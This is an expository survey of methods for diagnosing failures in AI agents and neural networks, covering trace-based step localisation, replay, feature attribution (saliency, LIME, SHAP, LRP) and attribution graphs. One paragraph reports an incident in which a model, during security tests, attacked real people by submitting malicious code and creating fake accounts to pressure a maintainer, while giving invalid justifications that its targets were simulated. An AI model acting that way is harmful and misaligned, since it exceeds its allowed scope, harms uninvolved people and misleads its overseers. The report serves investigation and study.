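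*Diagnosis-Driven Automatic Repair for Agentic Workflow via Symbolic Inference* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how to produce such constraints automatically. Its system, FlowFixer, works on agents built from ready-made blocks on platforms such as Dify and n8n. A language model reads the task, the settings and the connections of each block, and writes conditions that a computer can check. For a block that plans a trip, the conditions include that the itinerary is not empty, that the block runs after the one that supplies the travel guide, and that the plan fits the user's budget.

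FlowFixer gives each block a suspicion score based on how many of its conditions failed and how early it comes in the workflow, since an early mistake can affect every later block. It then chooses among 16 possible root causes, such as a poorly written prompt or a missing check on an input, and tries a matching repair. These repairs worked in 71.3% of cases. A successful repair is better evidence of a correct diagnosis than agreement with a label, because it shows that the workflow runs properly after the change, though a repair further downstream can also hide a fault.

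A constraint can also contain the same mistake as the agent. If the language model writing FlowFixer's check for the hotel run put the month first, as the searcher did, 05/04 would match the user's date and step 2 would pass.

### Looking inside the model that reads the trace

Zheng and colleagues asked whether language models do badly at this task because they can't recognise the decisive step or because they fail to report it. They gave failed runs to seven small open models and recorded each model's internal activations at the end of every step. They trained a *linear probe* on these activations to separate the decisive step from the others. A linear probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results.

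The probes found the right step far more often than the models' answers did. For Qwen 7B, the best of three prompting strategies found it in 14% of short runs and 7% of long runs, while the probe found it in 48% and 29%. The researchers conclude that the models contain information about the decisive step that does not reach their answers. To try to pass it on, they identified the attention heads (parts of the network that select which earlier text to use) that focused most on the decisive step, and fed those heads' selections into the heads that most influenced the answer. This raised the accuracy of Qwen 0.5B on short runs from 24% to 38%.

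The probes had an advantage in this comparison because they were trained on runs with the decisive step marked, while the prompted models saw no examples. A probe may partly learn the annotators' habits, such as where in a run they tend to place the mistake. In *ReCast*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that a model's raw activations separate decisive steps from others only to a limited extent, and they had to train another network to improve the separation. The two results are compatible, since a probe can outperform prompted models that do poorly and still be wrong more than half the time. A probe also gives no reason for its choice, so the developer gets only a step number and has to work out what is wrong with that step.

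Recording that a run failed is easy, but marking the step where it went wrong is much harder, so several groups have looked for methods that don't need labelled runs. SOAP, a method from Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues, starts with a collection of failed runs in which no steps are marked. It uses an open language model to turn each step into a list of numbers. Most steps are ordinary even in a failed run, so the common patterns in these numbers mainly reflect ordinary behaviour. SOAP gives a high suspicion score to any step that fits a chosen set of these patterns badly.

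SOAP then corrects for the tendency to blame later steps. It uses the model's attention to estimate how much each step draws on earlier ones, and passes some of the suspicion back:

$$\tilde{S}_i = S_i + \gamma B_i$$

*S<sub>i</sub>* is the step's own score, and *B<sub>i</sub>* is the average score of the later steps that draw on it, weighted by how strongly they do so. The number *γ*, between 0 and 1, sets how much *B<sub>i</sub>* counts. Suppose *γ* is 1 and, in the hotel run, step 2 scores 0.5 and the steps that depend on it average 0.6, while step 5 scores 0.7 and the one step after it scores 0.3. Step 2 would then total 1.1 and step 5 would total 1.0, so SOAP would correctly choose step 2 even though step 5's own score is higher.

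With a model of 9 billion parameters, SOAP found the right step in 47.6% of Who&When's short runs and 34.5% of its long ones, close to the results of the much larger models in Zheng and colleagues' study. On two parts of TraceElephant, it found the right step in 35.7% and 23.2% of runs. The researchers used labelled runs to choose SOAP's settings, including *γ* and the set of patterns, so the method isn't entirely free of labels.

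Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, get their scores from a by-product of how companies train agents. They compare a model that has learned from rewards with the version that existed before that training:

$$A(s,a) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)}$$

Here *π* is the probability that the trained model gives to action *a* in situation *s*, *π<sub>ref</sub>* is the earlier version's probability, and *β* is a constant. If the earlier version would have taken an action 10% of the time and the trained one only 2%, the score is negative, because training on rewards has taught the model to avoid that action. The researchers prove that under ideal training the score equals the action's expected advantage over the model's average choice. In tests that included Who&When, the score was nearly as accurate as a method trained specifically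 to find the decisive step. Computing it requires access to both versions of the model, which companies often don't release.

These scores differ from SHAP-style feature attribution, which divides a single output among its inputs, but they have a similar limitation. A score for step 2 gives the developer a reason to read that step, but it doesn't establish that the step caused the failure.

### Changing a step and running the agent again

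To establish that a step caused a failure, you have to change the step and see what happens, which is Zeller's test applied to an agent. DoVer, for example, changes a suspected step in a failed run and checks whether the failure disappears. AgenTracer uses the same idea to produce training data. According to Zhu and Pu, it generates labelled runs by replaying runs with changes and by planting faults, and a model can then learn from them to find decisive steps.

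In the hotel run, the developer would restore everything to its state just before step 2, change the date to one that the tool reads as 4 May, and let the agents continue on their own. If they book a room, she has evidence that the date mattered. She could test her suspicion of the booker the same way, by rewording its call at step 5, but the tool would reject the offer again because H7 would still be for April. Someone who only read the log might have found both explanations equally convincing.

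A single replay is not enough, because language models make partly random choices and a run may succeed the second time with nothing changed. Huo and colleagues point out that developers then can't easily tell a real defect from an accident of sampling. Developers can address this by replaying both the corrected and uncorrected versions several times. Suppose the agents book a room in 9 of 10 replays with the corrected date, but in only 1 of 10 when step 2 stays as it was and everything after it runs again. The difference is good evidence that the wrong date caused the failure. If the uncorrected version had succeeded in 8 of 10 replays, the developer would have learned very little from the corrected version's 9 successes.

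The replacement must also do only the job of the step it replaces. If she rewrote step 4 so that the planner named a specific hotel with a free room on 4 May, the booking would go through and step 4 would look like the cause, but only because her rewrite had done the searcher's work.

Replaying a run from an earlier step requires restoring the environment to its state at that step. Oh and colleagues note that an agent may send an email or delete a file, and it can't undo either. Even a search can return a different result an hour later, once somebody else has taken the room. The developer therefore needs a simulated copy of the tools or a recording of everything they returned, but a recording lacks results for any search the original run didn't make, such as one for what was available in Lyon on 4 May.

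Chen and colleagues measured how much replay adds. Their method picked out suspect steps from the full trace, then reran the system from those steps with changes. Replay raised accuracy at identifying the faulty step from 30.3% to 33.3%, or about six more runs out of 220. This gain is disappointing given the strong argument for replay. One likely reason is that replay can confirm or reject only the steps already picked out. The benchmark's labels may also lower the score. If the planner was supposed to check dates in the hotel run, replay would correctly show that changing step 2 rescues the run, but that answer would be marked wrong because the label is step 4.

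Investigators have also used replay on a serious real incident. In July 2026, during cybersecurity tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 acted against real people who had nothing to do with the tests. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) examines how the model's failure to act as intended contributed. The investigators reran the evaluation in simulated copies and asked the model about its scope (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). In the replays, as in the original incident, the model often reasoned that its targets were part of a simulation, and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations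 where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. An investigator relying on the reasoning in the original trace could easily have concluded that the model attacked because it believed its targets were simulated. The replays cast doubt on that explanation, but they reran the finished model, so they could not show what in its training had produced the behaviour.

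## Feature attribution tested as a debugging tool

Feature attribution methods score each part of a model's input by how much it contributed to one output. For a photograph, the scores form a heatmap over the pixels. Engineers can use these methods on neural networks that produce no readable record of their reasoning, and the papers that introduced the methods often list debugging as a use. In Sheh and Monteath's terms, most attribution methods show which attributes mattered but not how the model used them.

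### Saliency and LIME

Gradient saliency measures how much a model's score for a class would change if one pixel changed slightly. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, define it for a class *c* and an image *I*<sub>0</sub> as

$$w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

where *S<sub>c</sub>* is the score for the class. A large value of *w* at a pixel, positive or negative, means that a small change there has a large effect. One backward pass through the network gives the values for every pixel.

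The slope can be misleading. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of an output that rises from 0 to 1 as its only input goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. If the input is 2, the slope is zero, so the input gets no credit even though the output depends on nothing else. Their method, integrated gradients, adds up the slopes from a neutral *baseline*, such as an all-black image, to the actual input. In the example, the method gives the input a score of 1 with a baseline of 0.

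LIME needs no access to the network's internals. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes how it would explain the classification of a message. LIME makes thousands of copies of the message with random words removed, runs the classifier on all of them, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, counting the copies closest to the original most. Each word's weight is its score. For images, LIME greys out patches instead of removing words. Relying on patches limits what it can explain. If a model labels every sepia photograph "retro", for example, no patch is more responsible than any other.

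### Shapley values for two bumpers

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. The players are the inputs, and the payoff is the difference between this output and the model's average output. The score for input *i* is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr]$$

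Here *N* is the set of all *M* inputs, and *f*(*S*) is the expected output when only the inputs in *S* are known. This means revealing the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging how much each one changes the expected output.

Take a hypothetical robot with a left and a right bumper. In its test data, something presses each bumper half the time, independently of the other. The robot stops (an output of 1) only if both bumpers are pressed, which makes its rule an AND function. With nothing known, the expected output is 1/4. If both bumpers are pressed, the calculation is:

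| Order | Change from left bumper | Change from right bumper |
|---|---|---|
| Left first | 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4 | 1 − 1/2 = 1/2 |
| Right first | 1 − 1/2 = 1/2 | 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4 |
| Average | 3/8 | 3/8 |

The two scores add up to 3/4, the difference between the actual output and the average one. People tend to divide credit the same way. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) reports a study in which 34 people divided credit between a fever and a cough for raising a patient's disease risk from 20 to 80. The rise required both symptoms. The most common answer was 30 each, the same split SHAP gives.

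Other methods can divide the credit differently. Suppose a function returns the smaller of its two inputs, which are 1 and 3, and the baseline is zero for both. Sundararajan and colleagues show that integrated gradients give all the credit to the input of 1, while Shapley values give each input half. They call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective". Scores also depend on the baseline, so *XAI-Units* (2025), a set of tests for attribution methods on models with known answers, has to fix one before calculating the correct scores.

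### Two faults with the same scores

Now suppose that the robot is meant to stop if *either* bumper is pressed. Two versions of its software get this wrong in different places:

```
Version A
stop = left and right              (should be "or")

Version B
limit = 2                          (should be 1)
stop = (left + right) >= limit
```

The left bumper hits a chair and the robot keeps going. In both versions, the Shapley values for this failure are +1/8 for the left bumper and −3/8 for the right. A correct program would have stopped the robot, with Shapley values of +3/8 for the left bumper and −1/8 for the right.

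An engineer who compared the scores with the correct ones would see that the unpressed right bumper had too much influence, so the software must be combining the two signals wrongly. But she couldn't tell from the scores whether to change an operator or a limit. She could find out by reading the two lines of code, but a neural network may have millions of weights.

Exact Shapley values depend only on what a program outputs for each combination of inputs and on how common those combinations are. Two programs that always give the same outputs for the same inputs therefore get the same Shapley values, even if their defects are in different internal parts. This means the values alone can't identify the defective part.

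Sundararajan and colleagues require this property, which they call *implementation invariance*. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) says that attributions must "ignore all aspects of specific implementation". This is reasonable for sharing credit among inputs, but it is a serious limitation for finding an internal fault, because such a fault is in the implementation.

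Some methods break the requirement that networks with identical behaviour get identical attributions. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes a network's output score backwards through each layer to the pixels, can produce different heatmaps for two such networks. The difference wouldn't show the engineer which layer to inspect, because the scores still belong to pixels. To identify an internal part, she would need a method that scores or changes the network's own units.

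The argument applies only to faults inside the program. A score for each input can point to a defective sensor reading, or to a misleading pattern in the training data that is visible in the input. The best-known successes of attribution are of this kind.

### The horse classifier and the tag

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, compared a neural network with an older type of classifier that summarises an image's patches statistically. Both were trained on a standard collection of 9,963 photographs, and both recognised horses well in tests. LRP heatmaps for the neural network highlighted the horse and rider, but for the older model they highlighted the lower left corner of some photographs, which contained a small source tag, often described as a copyright tag. About a fifth of the horse photographs had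 one, which nobody had noticed in the years the collection had been in use.

The researchers then tested the suspicion by editing photographs. When they cut the tag out of horse photographs, the older model's score for "horse" fell sharply, while the neural network's output barely changed. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the older model's answer changed from "car" to "horse". These experiments meet Zeller's standard for showing a cause. Most of the difficulty was in knowing what to change, because nobody had suspected the tag before seeing the heatmap.

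Ribeiro and colleagues made a similar discovery when they used LIME to examine a text classifier that was 94% accurate at separating messages about Christianity from those about atheism. LIME gave high scores to words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. Ordinary testing would not have revealed the problem, because the test messages had the same headers.

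Someone still has to look at the heatmaps, and a large collection of images produces thousands of them. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed SpRAy, which groups similar heatmaps so that a person can review a few typical ones. Using it, they found four strategies for recognising horses, two of which relied on the tag. They also found that the neural network recognised some aeroplanes from the plain blue padding added to make the images square, which they had missed when inspecting the heatmaps by hand. In *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, Hinns and Martens (2025) summarise the scores by named parts of an image, such as a dog's eyes. They report that this reveals reliance on watermarks and backgrounds even when test performance hardly changes.

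These cases show that attribution can lead people to faults in training data. Researchers mostly publish the faults they find, so we can't estimate from these cases how often attribution misses such faults or raises a false alarm.

### Planting four kinds of fault

To measure this, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, planted faults in image classifiers and compared 15 attribution methods, including gradient saliency, LIME and a version of SHAP. They tested four kinds of fault:

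- **Misleading backgrounds.** Every bird in the training pictures was in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The trained network could tell the two backgrounds apart 97% of the time with no animal in the picture.
- **Wrong labels.** The researchers swapped the labels on 10% of the training pictures.
- **Lost weights.** They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting from the layer nearest the output.
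- **Unfamiliar inputs.** They gave networks pictures of a kind that was not in their training data.

The researchers compared heatmaps using a measure of visual similarity that is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

The methods did well on the misleading backgrounds. Their heatmaps had a similarity of 0.78 to 0.98 with an expected map, although the researchers built that map partly from each method's own scores for an empty background. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70 against a stricter map that gave the whole background equal importance, and the other two scored below 0.1.

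Wrong labels were much harder to detect. The researchers made two heatmaps of the same training picture, one from a network trained with the correct label and one from a network trained with the wrong label. The similarity between the two was 0.73 to 0.99, so an engineer looking at the second heatmap would have had little reason to suspect the label. The mislabelled run 14 in the rubble robot's training data is the same kind of fault. A heatmap only shows which parts of one picture mattered to the network, with no link back to the training data like the one in the robot's tracing explanation.

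Some methods also failed to show that weights had been lost. Guided backpropagation, a modified form of gradient saliency, produced almost the same heatmap after the researchers randomised the upper layers, as did some versions of LRP. An engineer could see a sensible outline of a dog without realising that the network had lost much of what it had learned. For unfamiliar inputs, heatmaps from the right and wrong networks sometimes looked alike, even though most methods ranked the pixels in completely different orders for the two networks. A computer could therefore have detected a difference that a person would miss.

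The researchers then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. The participants saw pictures, predictions and heatmaps, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend selling the model. SmoothGrad, one of the three methods used, averages gradient maps over noisy copies of a picture. The median ratings included:

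| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| No planted fault | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Misleading backgrounds | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

People firmly rejected the model with wrong labels, but most said this was because its predictions were wrong. The heatmaps were more informative about the misleading backgrounds. Most people noticed that the heatmaps highlighted something unexpected, but some still recommended the model. Adebayo and colleagues caution that people may rely more on heatmaps in a subject where they can't judge the predictions themselves. The study measured only whether people would reject a faulty model, which is easier than finding out what is wrong with it.

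### When nobody knows what to look for

An engineer who already suspects that a model relies on the background can check whether a heatmap highlights it. Finding the problem is harder when nobody suspects it, as in the case that made the horse classifier famous. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this harder case in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*.

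The researchers trained networks on X-rays of hands, X-rays of knees and pictures of dogs. In each faulty network, one class had a *shortcut*, an irrelevant signal that gave away the answer, such as a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. To confirm that a network relied on the shortcut, they added the signal to pictures it had put in other classes. They counted the network as faulty if more than 85% of these pictures switched to the shortcut's class, and as healthy if fewer than 10% switched for every signal.

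Four attribution methods highlighted the tag when it was in the picture. Unfortunately, they also highlighted it for healthy networks. The table shows how closely heatmaps of dog pictures with a tag matched a map that highlighted nothing but the tag:

| Method | Faulty network | Healthy network |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.79 | 0.77 |
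| Guided backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The gradient method made the healthy network look slightly more suspicious than the faulty one. The difference was larger for hand X-rays, where integrated gradients scored 0.67 for the faulty network and 0.46 for the healthy one. No method reliably revealed the blur.

The researchers also compared faulty and healthy networks' heatmaps of ordinary pictures, which had no tag. They conclude that these heatmaps would not alert an engineer to an unknown shortcut. But for hand X-rays, three of the methods had similarities of 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak by the paper's own rule of thumb, so the heatmaps did differ. Their conclusion still seems right in practice, because an engineer seldom has a healthy copy of her network for comparison, and a heatmap can't highlight a tag that isn't in the picture.

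Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Some participants were warned about possible shortcuts. Besides SmoothGrad, the study included TCAV, which measures how much a named concept affects a prediction, and influence functions, which rank training examples by their effect on it. These were the median recommendations on the same five-point scale:

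| Explanation | Healthy, no warning | Healthy, warning | Faulty, no warning | Faulty, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Heatmaps made people somewhat more cautious about the faulty model, but only the group given both a warning and TCAV clearly rejected it. This makes sense because TCAV tests for a concept that someone has thought to name.

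*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic. It proposes another way to compare explanations from models with and without a shortcut, and argues that some explanations may reveal a shortcut that wasn't already known. Uninformative explanations can also do harm. In an experiment in *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), people given them were worse at predicting a classifier's decisions than people given no explanation.

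### Retesting the watermark

The false alarms raise the question of whether the horse classifier's heatmap highlighted the tag because the model relied on it or just because a tag is bright and has sharp edges. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues tested this in *Feature salience* (2026), using 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs. In one training set, 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures had a translucent watermark over part of the image. In another, half of each had the watermark, so it gave no clue to the animal. A third set had no watermarks.

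The networks trained on the uneven set did use the watermark. Their performance fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark stopped being a clue, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

The researchers then applied five attribution methods, including LRP with the settings from the horse study. The watermarked area received about twice the average importance, regardless of how the network had been trained. Whether the test picture had a watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in these scores. Whether the watermark had been useful or irrelevant in training explained only 2% or 3%. The scores were highest for networks that had never seen a watermark in training. A simple edge-detection filter, which doesn't use the network, produced similar maps.

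This weakens the heatmap as evidence in the horse case, but not the conclusion, which also rests on cutting out the tag and pasting it onto a car. LRP also highlighted the horse and rider for the neural network, which is hard to explain if LRP just highlights the most prominent features of an image. The comparison is imperfect because the two classifiers were of different kinds.

Clark and colleagues' result may also not hold for stronger shortcuts. Their watermark was only a partial clue, and they ignored the sign of each score. In *Cluster Paths* (2025), the shortcut was a coloured square on pictures of animals. When the square was red or blue, colours that went with a particular class, four methods put almost all the importance inside it. When it was green or cyan, which gave no clue, the importance spread out. A green square is presumably about as eye-catching as a red one, so the heatmaps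 reflected what the network had learned. An engineer can't know in advance whether a heatmap will do this, so she should remove the highlighted object and check whether the prediction changes.

Several recent methods try to make attribution more useful by scoring something other than pixels. *Which Modality Decides?* (2026) scores the overall influence of the image and of the text in models that use both. In one medical dataset, planting a hospital marker in the image changed the dominant influence from text (71.7%) to the image (77.7%). The method flags predictions with an unusual balance of influences, so the engineer doesn't have to guess the shortcut first. At one setting, it detected 81% of text shortcuts, with false-alarm rates of 4.4% and 6.7% on the two datasets.

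*Hide and Seek* (2026) scores concepts. As networks came to depend more on a planted shortcut, its scores for the real concepts fell, as they should, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.82 on two datasets. None of the three versions of a rival method did this on both datasets. The people who designed the method also ran the test, as is usual with new methods.

The most relevant advance for faults in training data is the method in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (Bacha and George, 2025), which links a prediction to specific regions of specific training images. The method identified harmful training examples behind misclassifications and revealed shortcuts based on small patches that conventional attribution missed. For the rubble robot, the equivalent would be tracing the fall back to run 14.

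Finding a shortcut is also a separate task from removing it. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, retested several ways of correcting classifiers when training data is scarce. Methods that used explanations generally did better than those that didn't. However, many of the correction methods depend on identifying which pictures contain the shortcut, and SpRAy did this poorly when the features were complex or very few pictures lacked the shortcut.

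### Attribution compared with traces for AI agents

These tests all concern models that make one prediction at a time. In *From Features to Actions*, Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026) asked whether attribution also works for language-model agents, whose failures can develop over many steps. They concluded that attribution methods "cannot be applied reliably" to diagnosing such failures, but that trace-based methods consistently locate them.

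They used traces from 50 airline customer-service tasks, carried out by an agent based on OpenAI's o4-mini, and 33 web-research tasks, carried out by one based on GPT-4.1. GPT-5 acted as the judge. It read each trace without being told whether the run had succeeded, and flagged violations in six categories. The results for the airline tasks were:

| Category of violation | Failed runs flagged | Successful runs flagged |
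|---|---|---|
| Keeping to the user's goal | 63% | 42% |
| Noticing and recovering from errors | 68% | 68% |
| Keeping track of the situation | 53% | 19% |
| Using tools correctly | 32% | 45% |
| Choosing the right tool | 26% | 29% |
| Following the plan | 21% | 13% |

Problems with state tracking (the paper's term for keeping track of the situation) were 2.7 times as common in failed runs as in successful ones. Runs flagged for these problems succeeded 37.5% of the time, compared with 73.5% for runs without the flag. A developer could reasonably start by checking how the agent stores booking information.

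To compare this with attribution, the researchers trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, to predict success from the six flags, then applied SHAP to it. Keeping to the goal had the highest average score (0.47), followed by state tracking and correct tool use (both 0.42).

This was not a fair test of attribution, because SHAP explained the statistical model rather than the agent. The model's only inputs were the judge's six yes-or-no flags for each run. Those flags contain no information about individual steps, so no method could have used them to find the step where a run went wrong. In a model like this, a SHAP value is essentially a flag's weight multiplied by the flag's difference from its average, so the experiment compared the judge's flags with a summary of the same flags.

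The study didn't test whether the traces located faults either. Nobody planted a fault, marked the decisive step or checked the flags against human judgements. About half of the failed airline runs had no state-tracking flag, while some successful runs did. Two-thirds of the successful runs had a flag for poor error recovery, so a developer who treated every flag as a diagnosis would spend a lot of time on runs that had worked.

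The numbers of runs are also inconsistent. The percentages for the airline tasks exactly match 19 failures and 31 successes, with state-tracking flags on 10 of the failures and 6 of the successes. But the paper's summary of results lists 22 failures and 28 successes. The simplest explanation is that three runs counted as successes were failures. In that case, the correct ratio would be between 2.1 and 5.5 instead of 2.7, depending on how many of the three had the flag.

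The evidence is modest even with the original counts. By an exact test, chance alone would produce a difference at least as unlikely as 10 of 19 against 6 of 31 about 3% of the time. Across six categories, the chance of at least one such difference could be as high as 16%.

The web tasks provide even weaker evidence. Only 2 of the 33 runs succeeded, which is 6.1%, although the paper gives the accuracy as 17.39%. The judge flagged a wrong choice of tool in 15 of the 31 failures and in neither success. The ratio of the failure rate to the success rate for this flag is therefore infinite, and the paper describes this type of mistake as decisive. But if the 15 flags had been assigned to the 33 runs at random, there would have been a 29% chance that neither success was flagged.

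A more reliable difference still wouldn't establish a cause. A hard task could make an agent both lose track of the situation and fail. An agent that has already gone wrong may also lose track while trying to recover. The judge wasn't told the outcomes, but it could probably infer some from the traces. Chaduvula and colleagues acknowledge that their method supports "primarily correlational rather than causal conclusions".

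Their general view may well be right, since an engineer needs to know what happened during a run to find the step that went wrong. But this experiment adds little evidence for it. In a better experiment, researchers would plant faults at known steps, give some developers the traces and others attribution scores for the agent itself, and count how many in each group found the faults.

### Scoring an agent's tools and steps

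Researchers can apply Shapley values directly to an agent if they choose suitable players. *AgentSHAP* (2025) treats the agent's tools as the players and estimates how much each tool contributed to a response. This could show a developer that an agent depends heavily on an unreliable search tool, but not which call to the tool went wrong.

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) attributes outcomes to the steps of a run. The method replays the run with one step changed and measures how the probability of each outcome changes. Because some failures need two mistakes, it can also calculate Shapley values for the steps. Trying every order would take too many reruns, so it samples some of the orders. In a test on an artificial model in which two steps jointly determined the outcome, those steps scored 0.44 and 0.45, and a third, irrelevant step scored about 0.

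This could help with the variant of the hotel booking that had no single decisive step, because it would divide the blame between the wrong date and the expired card. The scores come from rerunning the agent with changes, so they are better evidence of a cause than the judge's flags. However, they identify only a step, not the fault behind it.

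## Tracing the computation inside a language model

Two programs that always give the same outputs get the same Shapley values, so these scores for a network's inputs can't show which internal part is defective. To find that part, an engineer needs a record of the computation between input and output. MYCIN's record consisted of rules that it could print in English. A language model's record is a huge set of numbers for each word it produces, and nobody chose what each number means.

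In March 2025, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published two papers on turning those numbers into a readable trace. Many language models also write out their reasoning before answering, which looks like a trace anyone can read. It is hard to know whether either kind of trace matches what the model computed.

### Building an attribution graph

A language model's attention layers move information from one token to another. Other layers, made of units called neurons, process the information at each token. Many neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things, so Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues replaced them with a more readable substitute in *Circuit Tracing* (2025).

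Researchers trained a second network to reproduce the output of the language model's neurons using *features*, units that are inactive most of the time. The training penalised inaccurate output and having many features active at once. The resulting features often have a recognisable meaning, such as "Texas" or "a number ending in 6". The largest such network for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, has 30 million features, with an average of 235 active at each token.

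The substitute only approximates the original model. In a test on a smaller model, the substitute and the original had the same most likely next token on half of the prompts. The researchers therefore add a correction, called an *error term*, wherever the substitute differs from the original on the prompt they are studying. They also copy the original's attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on the others. The corrected substitute then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, although it may compute that output differently.

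The next step is to calculate how much each active feature contributes to later ones. The contribution of a source feature *s* to a target feature *t* is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where *a<sub>s</sub>* is the source's activity and *w<sub>s→t</sub>* is the strength of the connection on this prompt. If a "Dallas" feature had an activity of 4 and a connection of 0.5 to a "Texas" feature, it would contribute 2. The contributions from features, tokens and error terms add up to the target's total input. Together they form an *attribution graph*, a map of which features led to which others and finally to the output.

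Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of links, so the researchers prune it by removing the features with the least influence on the output. To calculate influence, they rescale the links into each feature so that their sizes add up to 1, multiply the links along each path to the output, and add up the results. Suppose "Dallas" supplies half the input to "Texas", and "Texas" supplies 40% of the input to the answer "Austin". That path counts for 0.2. If "Dallas" also supplies 10% of the answer's input directly, its total influence is 0.3. The researchers also group similar features by hand. On one prompt, the default pruning setting left 55 items in the graph and a gentler setting left 236.

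The last step is to test the graph by changing features in the original model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) did this for a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph suggested that the model had first identified Texas and then its capital. When the researchers suppressed the "Texas" features and activated "California" features found with a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

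This is Zeller's test of changing a suspected cause, applied inside a network. The test is needed because the graph describes the substitute model rather than the original. In Sheh and Monteath's terms, the graph is at best partially introspective until somebody tests it on the original. Ameisen and colleagues found that a feature's influence in the graph predicted fairly well the effect of switching it off in the original (a rank correlation of 0.72). However, when they made the same change to both models, the differences between the models' responses grew substantially from layer to layer. The graphs are therefore more reliable for short chains of cause and effect than for long ones.

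### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Most people add 36 and 59 by adding 6 and 9, writing down the 5, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The attribution graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku shows two main routes that run side by side:

| | Rough size | Last digit |
|---|---|---|
| Input | One number is near 36 and the other near 60 | One number ends in 6 and the other in 9 |
| Result | The sum is near 92 | The sum ends in 5 |

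The model answers 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5. It has in effect memorised the addition table for single digits, but nothing in the graph corresponds to carrying a 1.

Ameisen and colleagues tested the routes separately. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model confidently answered 98. The answer was still roughly the right size, but its last digit was now that of 9 plus 9. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 9, the model answered 91, although by the same logic it should have answered 92.

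Lindsey and colleagues then asked the model how it had got its answer. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, "carried the 1", and added the tens. The graph for this longer conversation contained the same addition features as before, so the model had not switched to the school method. Training had adjusted the model's weights until its answers were right, but nothing in training required its method of adding to match its explanation, which it learned from text in which people explain how they add.

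The answer is correct, so there is no fault to find. If a model with the same two routes had answered 85, the last digit would be right and the error would be in the route that estimates the size of the sum. Anyone who believed the model's explanation would wrongly conclude that it had forgotten to carry the 1.

The graph also shows where else a fault in this part of the network might cause errors. The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 was active in astronomical tables, where the model had to predict the end time of a measurement, and in academic references. When the model was predicting the year of volume 36 of a journal, the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding 9 and 9, and the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. A defect in that feature could produce wrong dates in a bibliography, which a developer would have little reason to connect with wrong sums.

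### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even in those examples the graphs capture only a small part of what the model does.

Error terms are one reason the graph can leave part of a computation unexplained. They supply input to other features, but they have no readable meaning, and the graph does not show what causes them. When the researchers gave the model a request for malicious software in scrambled spelling, almost everything in the graph for the scrambled words was an error term. The model refused, but the researchers could not trace how it had recognised the request.

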